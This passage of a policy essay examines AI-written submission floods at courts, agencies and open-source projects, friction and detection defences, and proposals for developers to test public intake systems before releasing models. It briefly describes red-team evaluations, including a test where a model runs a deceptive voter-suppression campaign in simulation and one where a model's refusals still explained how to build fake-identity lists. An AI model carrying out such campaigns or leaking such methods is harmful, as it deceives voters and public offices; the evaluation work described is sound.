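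They judge the near-term risk highest where a submission can bring in money and the difficulty of filing once kept people away, as in courts and tax offices. Their more serious cases fit this description, including Dutch objections to property valuations, civil claims in Britain and South Korea, and submissions to the German social courts, where some letters ran to more than 4,000 pages.

The factors come largely from theory and earlier surges, and nobody has yet tested whether they predict floods. They fit the courts, Clarkesworld and the credit complaints well, but would fit the FCC docket, the California emails and Utah's tip line only if "gain" included influencing or obstructing a decision. An agency that considered only financial gain when auditing its services would probably rank its comment docket as safe.

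In 56% of the survey's 84 cases, governments had responded explicitly to the surge. They introduced AI tools in 21 cases (25%), added friction in 14 (17%), and redesigned the service in 13 (15%). Most of the tools handled a single step, such as spotting fake medical certificates in Brazil. The redesigns were also small. South Korea, for example, introduced a way to check whether a case number was genuine.

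### Whether friction will be enough

Schmitz and colleagues expect friction, such as fees and limits, to stop most floods from overwhelming a service. These measures are quick to introduce, while a new computer system can take years. They warn that the burden falls mainly on people who are poor, vulnerable or less comfortable online.

They are more confident that friction works than their evidence justifies. They didn't measure whether any of the responses succeeded. Their precedents for the future are mass comment campaigns and American women's suffrage petitions from 1908 to 1920, when someone had to go door to door for signatures. They also say that reintroducing freedom of information fees in Australia appears effective, but Parliament never passed the fee. Among the eight cases here, arXiv's cap and the CFPB's new checks are too recent to judge, and the courts' fee didn't prevent a surge.

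In an essay on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and his co-author Sanders are more pessimistic about defences in general. They describe an arms race in which institutions adopt AI to cope with AI-written submissions, and predict that the defensive side "will never achieve supremacy". They doubt that any editor or tool will remain able to tell human writing from machine writing. Magazines that want only human work would then have to accept submissions only from authors they trust.

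The evidence on detectors supports only part of this. Muse-Glimmer shows that one new model can suddenly defeat a good detector. But Nakajima and Mizuno found no significant trend towards newer models being harder to catch, and GPT-5 was among the easiest. Desai and colleagues found that general-purpose models have become much better at detection since 2024. So far the advantage has moved back and forth. Neither study tested people determined to evade detection, so neither shows how detectors would fare in an arms race with them.

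The arms-race argument also applies less to some kinds of friction than to others. Software can now pass many CAPTCHAs, so they will keep getting less useful. A better model doesn't help anyone avoid a $405 fee or a limit of two papers a month, as long as the institution knows who is submitting. So friction can probably limit the number of submissions where the law allows such measures and each submission is worth little. It is much less promising against long submissions and valuable claims, or against well-funded fakery, since a company that paid 50 cents for each fake comment could easily have paid a dollar.

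How much the lost access matters depends on what people were submitting. A charge on information appeals in Scotland, where most decisions go at least partly the requester's way, would shut out many people with a good case. Deterring people from sending chatbot stories to Clarkesworld in 2023 would not have harmed its readers. It is harder to say how much lost access would matter in the courts. Georgetown Law says AI may help people go to court without a lawyer, but Levy says in MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* that they still very rarely win, so it is unclear whether they have gained much access to justice. The rise in settlements makes this harder to judge.

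Naito describes a scheme that makes people wait instead of pay, since rich and poor have the same number of hours. Anyone who exceeded a normal allowance would have to wait at an office that checked their identity, for perhaps two hours or more per submission. But a company could hire people to wait. Naito calculates that if it paid them $30 an hour and the wait was twice the base time, the base time would have to exceed 166 hours to deter a submission worth $10,000. Even a short wait would be hard for disabled people and those living far from an office. Naito offers the scheme only to show that his conditions can be met, and doesn't recommend it.

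Friction does less harm when it applies only above ordinary levels of use. Most scientists will never notice arXiv's monthly limit. The Dutch government stopped middlemen from collecting fees on certain property-tax objections but left homeowners free to object. A similar rule for credit-repair firms might relieve the CFPB without showing everyone else another warning. Schmitz and colleagues recommend preparing digital identity systems for the most exposed services. An office could then make applying easier by filling in details it already holds, while limiting how many applications each person can submit. Offices would still need another route for people who can't use the system or have good reason to stay anonymous.

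## Whether AI developers should test intake systems before releasing a model

An agency that wants a digital identity system or more caseworkers has to start long before a surge of submissions arrives, when it can only guess what people's chatbots will be able to do. The company building the next model knows more about what it will be able to do, so several researchers have proposed testing society's defences along with the models.

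### What developers test now

AI companies report pre-release test results in documents called system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, runs to more than 200 pages. Its topics include biological weapons, hacking, harmful requests, deception by the model and skill at professional work. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers misaligned models, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) tracks dangerous capabilities in three categories: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also lists tests of whether the model invents facts and obeys restrictions. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework lists similar dangers and adds harmful manipulation.

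None of the tests on these lists measures how much work a model's output makes for the people who have to read it.

Anthropic's test of influence campaigns is the closest to a test of intake systems. Testers take a version of the model with less training to refuse harmful requests and tell it to run a deceptive campaign lasting several weeks on simulated social media. In one of the two scenarios, it has to discourage a candidate's supporters from voting. The simulation bans accounts and limits posting, as real platforms do, to test whether the model can adapt. Mythos 5.1 had median scores of 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32. Anthropic still called the result inconclusive, partly because Claude simulated the targets and real people might not have believed the messages. An intake test could use the same simulated defences, but it would need human staff and a record of their hours.

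Other tests check whether the model refuses bad requests. In one conversation about elections, a user kept asking for a list of supporters with invented identities. The model kept refusing, but its refusals described how someone could construct such a list. This matters because many comments on the FCC docket were filed under invented identities. But refusal tests reveal little about most floods, which come from legitimate requests, such as a tenant asking for help with a letter about mould.

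The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) requires its signatories to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to society as a whole. Overloaded courts probably don't qualify, because the EU's AI Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much older chatbots can write a forty-page complaint.

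In the United States, a June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone uses that time to consider the models' effect on public offices.

### Proposals to test the defences as well

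Before releasing GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI hired outsiders as a "red team" to look for ways to misuse it. One of them, the technology researcher Aviv Ovadya, argued in Wired that this wasn't enough, because a company can fix its own model while everyone else remains exposed to the next model. He proposed "violet teaming", in which testers work out how a model could harm an institution or a public good, then use the same model to help build a defence. On a comment docket, testers might use the model to generate comments that duplicate-matching software can't group, then check whether the same model can sort them by argument without losing the unusual ones.

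*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), by Jamie Bernardi and colleagues, argues that restricting what models can do gets harder as more developers become able to build them, so societies also need to get better at avoiding, withstanding and repairing the harm. In 2025 the policy researcher Helen Toner suggested the term "adaptation buffer" for the time societies have to prepare between the release of the first model with a given ability and the point when almost anyone can use one.

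These writers were mostly concerned with threats such as cyberattacks and election manipulation, where a new model might make a sudden difference. For drafting complaints, the buffer ran out around 2023. The proposal is therefore more promising for abilities that ordinary users don't have yet.

### How much warning an office needs

A surge can arrive faster than an institution can react. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November, according to figures Naito cites. The trade press linked the jump to AI-assisted drafting, though a one-month jump can have other causes.

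Naito's model gives a rough idea of the warning an office needs. Suppose its capacity is fixed at $s$ times its present load, and the load grows by a fraction $g$ each year. The load then reaches capacity after

$$t = \frac{\ln s}{\ln(1+g)}$$

years. An office that uses 80% of its capacity has $s = 1.25$. If its load grows by 30% a year, it has about ten months. If the load doubles every year, as complaints to the CFPB did in 2025, it has less than four.

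Schmitz and colleagues think fees and limits may be the only measures an office can introduce once a surge is under way, so early warning would mainly benefit the people those measures would keep out.

Developers can use their models before release, as Anthropic's engineers did for large software projects, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Outside testers get less time. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, says in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) that it received access on 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the launch. In that time, it found that a version with some safeguards switched off rarely refused one kind of dangerous request, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that always refused. An ombudsman couldn't hire and train anyone in the 22 days between SecureBio's first access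 and the launch, but it could rewrite a form or brief its staff.

Fairness is another argument for developers testing intake systems. The developer may earn money when a customer uses its model to draft a complaint, while the office that reads the complaint only gets more work.

### What one more model adds

The obvious objection to testing before release is that anyone can already generate adequate text. A 1,500-word letter is about 2,000 tokens, the chunks of text that AI companies charge for. At Fable 5.2's price of $40 per million output tokens, writing it costs eight cents, and free chatbots can write one too. Halving that price would prompt hardly any more complaints. For ordinary letters, the objection seems right, and testing each new model would waste the office's time.

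The case against testing before release is much weaker for abilities that haven't yet shown up in the floods, such as those Schmitz and colleagues list for AI agents. An agent could watch for benefits its user might claim, gather the documents, reply before each deadline and pursue the case after a refusal. Many people give up when an office turns them down, and fewer would if software handled the appeal. Anthropic counts computer use among Fable 5.1's largest gains, so it would be sensible to test such a model on a copy of a benefits portal before millions of people use it on the real one.

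Another objection is that the strain comes from the combined use of all models. If a company held back a model because it overloaded a test office, customers could switch to a competitor, and the load on the real office would barely change. This is a good argument against using an intake test to decide whether to release a model. The results could still help offices prepare, and developers could share the work of testing, as they already do for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an AI agent reads. The security company Gray Swan built a prompt injection benchmark with British and American government testing institutes and several developers.

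Most users have honest purposes, so a developer that gets a bad test result could change how its model drafts complaints, but shouldn't make it refuse to write them. For example, if caseworkers take twice as long to find the point of a machine-written letter, the model could put the facts and the request on the first page and leave out unnecessary legal language. This would probably help the complainant too.

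Finally, preparing public services is the government's job. Schmitz and colleagues address all three of their recommendations to governments, and it would be odd for a software company to decide how much strain a court can bear. A company that kept a ranked list of the offices easiest to overwhelm would also have to protect it. But governments can't test an unreleased model on their own, so the developer could supply it and pay for staff time, while the agency or a public testing institute ran the trial and controlled the results.

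### A trial on a copy of the system

A lawful test needs an agency that has agreed to it and a copy of its intake software with no connection to the public form, the email inbox or live case files. Unlike Weiss's Medicaid comments, such a test wouldn't mislead the public or put false names on a real record. It could work like this:

1. The agency chooses closed cases whose outcomes it knows, removes personal details and reduces each case to a short list of facts.
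2. A model that is already public and the unreleased model each write submissions from these lists. The agency assigns every case at random to one of three groups, which contain original submissions, the public model's drafts or the new model's drafts.
3. Testers add the same number of fakes to each group, such as complaints about tenancies that don't exist.
4. Caseworkers process a random mix without knowing which group an item belongs to, while software records the time they take.
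5. Testers then increase the number of submissions in stages until a backlog forms, stop, and measure how long staff need to clear it.

The comparison with a model that is already public is the most important part of the design. If staff take the same time to handle drafts from both models, the office may well have a problem, but the new model doesn't make each letter harder to process.

The main measures are staff minutes per item, backlog, recovery time, fakes accepted and genuine submissions rejected. Testers need to plant fakes because an office's ordinary records don't show which fakes its staff missed.

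The caseworkers would know that a trial was under way, and some would read more suspiciously than usual. That would affect all three groups, so comparisons between them should be more reliable than the absolute numbers.

The agency should also decide beforehand what result would count as a problem, because otherwise it could explain away any result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, criticises Anthropic on similar grounds, for not making clear how high a score in its biological tests would have triggered the next threshold.

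In an example with invented numbers, a housing complaints office receives 500 complaints a week and has ten caseworkers, who each spend 30 hours a week on cases, or 18,000 minutes in total. For the trial, staff process 200 items from each group, including 20 fakes.

| | Original letters | Public model | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff minutes per item | 30 | 35 | 40 |
| Minutes needed for 500 complaints | 15,000 | 17,500 | 20,000 |
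| Share of weekly capacity | 83% | 97% | 111% |
| Fakes accepted | 4 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Genuine complaints rejected | 5 of 180 | 6 of 180 | 9 of 180 |

Half of the ten extra minutes come from a model that people can already use. If everyone switched to the new one, the office would fall behind by 2,000 minutes, or 50 complaints, a week, leaving 400 complaints waiting after eight weeks. If it then introduced a form that cut the time for each new complaint to 34 minutes, it would have 1,000 minutes a week to spare. The 400 waiting complaints would need 16,000 minutes, so clearing them would take 16 weeks, twice as long as the backlog took to build.

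The difference between four and eight fakes out of 20 could easily be due to chance, because its margin of error is about 28 percentage points either way. To have a good chance of detecting a real rise from 20% to 40%, the testers would need about 80 fakes in each group. The times are more precise. If they typically vary by 20 minutes from one complaint to another, the margin of error on the difference between two groups is about four minutes.

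The 400 machine-written letters would cost about $32 at Fable 5.2's price, but even this modest trial would take 350 staff hours, more than the whole office spends on cases in a week. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 ten weeks after Fable 5.1, and no complaints office could spare a week's work for every new model from every company. It would make more sense to run a trial only when models gain an ability that could change what people submit, such as filing and pursuing a claim without human help.

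The trial measures the time each submission takes, so it also can't predict how many more people will write in. The number of submissions depends on what millions of people decide to do with the model.

### Project Glasswing

The nearest precedent comes from computer security. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic published the *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time. The company considered the model too good at hacking for general release. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to selected organisations, including large software companies and the Linux Foundation, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. It also promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

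Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with extra safeguards, to the public nine weeks later. Glasswing therefore resembled violet teaming, because defenders used the dangerous model to prepare for others like it. How much they gained is uncertain. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI found that Mythos was much better at exploiting flaws, but found less clear evidence that it was better at finding them in practice.

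Early access would help a complaints office less than it helped software companies. Once a company has fixed a flaw and its customers have installed the update, later models can't exploit it, but an office that clears its backlog gets another 500 complaints the following week. Secrecy also matters less, since a letter-writing model doesn't become much more dangerous when the public learns what it can do.

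Glasswing is a better precedent in another respect, because finding flaws creates work for the people who repair them. According to Anthropic's technical account, more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched when the company announced the programme. Anthropic paid professional reviewers to check the most serious findings before it sent them out, partly to avoid overwhelming open-source maintainers.

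### Bug reports that got better

Those maintainers, many of them volunteers, had already dealt with a flood. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a free data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices. In *Death by a thousand slops*, a blog post from July 2025, he estimated that about a fifth of the security reports curl received that year were AI-written junk and that only about 5% of all reports described a real vulnerability. Each report occupied three or four people, often for half an hour each. At that rate, the team spent roughly 30 to 40 person-hours on reports for every real flaw it found. In January 2026, curl stopped paying rewards for reports to remove the incentive for junk reports.

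By April 2026 Stenberg was describing much less junk but many more reports. A lot of them were very good, and he was spending hours a day on them. Ending the rewards may have driven away some people who sent junk, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the Linux kernel's security team, which doesn't pay for reports, saw the same change. Willy Tarreau, a kernel developer, wrote that reports had risen from two or three a week about two years earlier to five to ten a day. Most were now correct, and the team had brought in more maintainers to handle them. It had also begun to get duplicates every day because different people were finding the same flaw with similar tools.

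This supports Naito's argument that more accurate AI doesn't necessarily reduce the work of review. A maintainer can close a worthless report once someone recognizes it, but a valid one needs a patch, tests and a new release. The same could happen at a complaints office. If a new model stopped inventing legal cases and helped tenants find every rule their landlord had broken, caseworkers might have far more to do, even though a test that measured only errors would show an improvement. The office would also be helping more people, so the result would be a reason to hire staff.

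### Notice, usage data and audits

Just telling agencies about a coming model would take a developer little effort, but the notice would have to be specific. An agency could act on a warning that the model can log in to a portal, fill in a form and answer follow-up questions without help, but it could do little with the news that the model writes better. Even with a specific warning, the agency would still have to work out what those abilities meant for its own caseload.

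Usage data would fill the biggest gap in a trial, because it shows what people are asking for. Schmitz and colleagues cite a study that classified about 1% of requests to Google's Gemini as help with government interaction. A single percentage for all services doesn't help a particular office, but monthly counts by country and type of service could. If requests for help with appeals against property valuations doubled in the Netherlands, Dutch tax offices might get several weeks' warning before the appeals arrived. The counts would need to be large enough to protect individual users. They would miss people who run a model on their own computer, and would include some who never send the draft they asked for. Even so, if several companies published the same counts, offices would have better warning than they do now.

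Agencies can audit their own services without waiting for developers. The survey by Schmitz and colleagues cost only about $200 in AI fees, plus the time of the person who checked the results. A proper audit would take more work than that survey, which searched for reported surges, but an agency could start with the survey's list of risk factors. An audit can show where a flood would do the most damage, but not how quickly caseworkers would tire of long letters or how many fakes they would miss.

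The trial is therefore most useful for the few services that look worst in an audit, such as a benefits office with no spare staff and a legal duty to decide every claim. It would be wasteful for a council team that gets twenty letters a week. Schmitz and colleagues also recommend that governments review in advance which responses the law allows. An agency that plans to rely on a fee or a page limit should find out, before it has a backlog, whether it may impose one, since changing the law can take longer than hiring staff.
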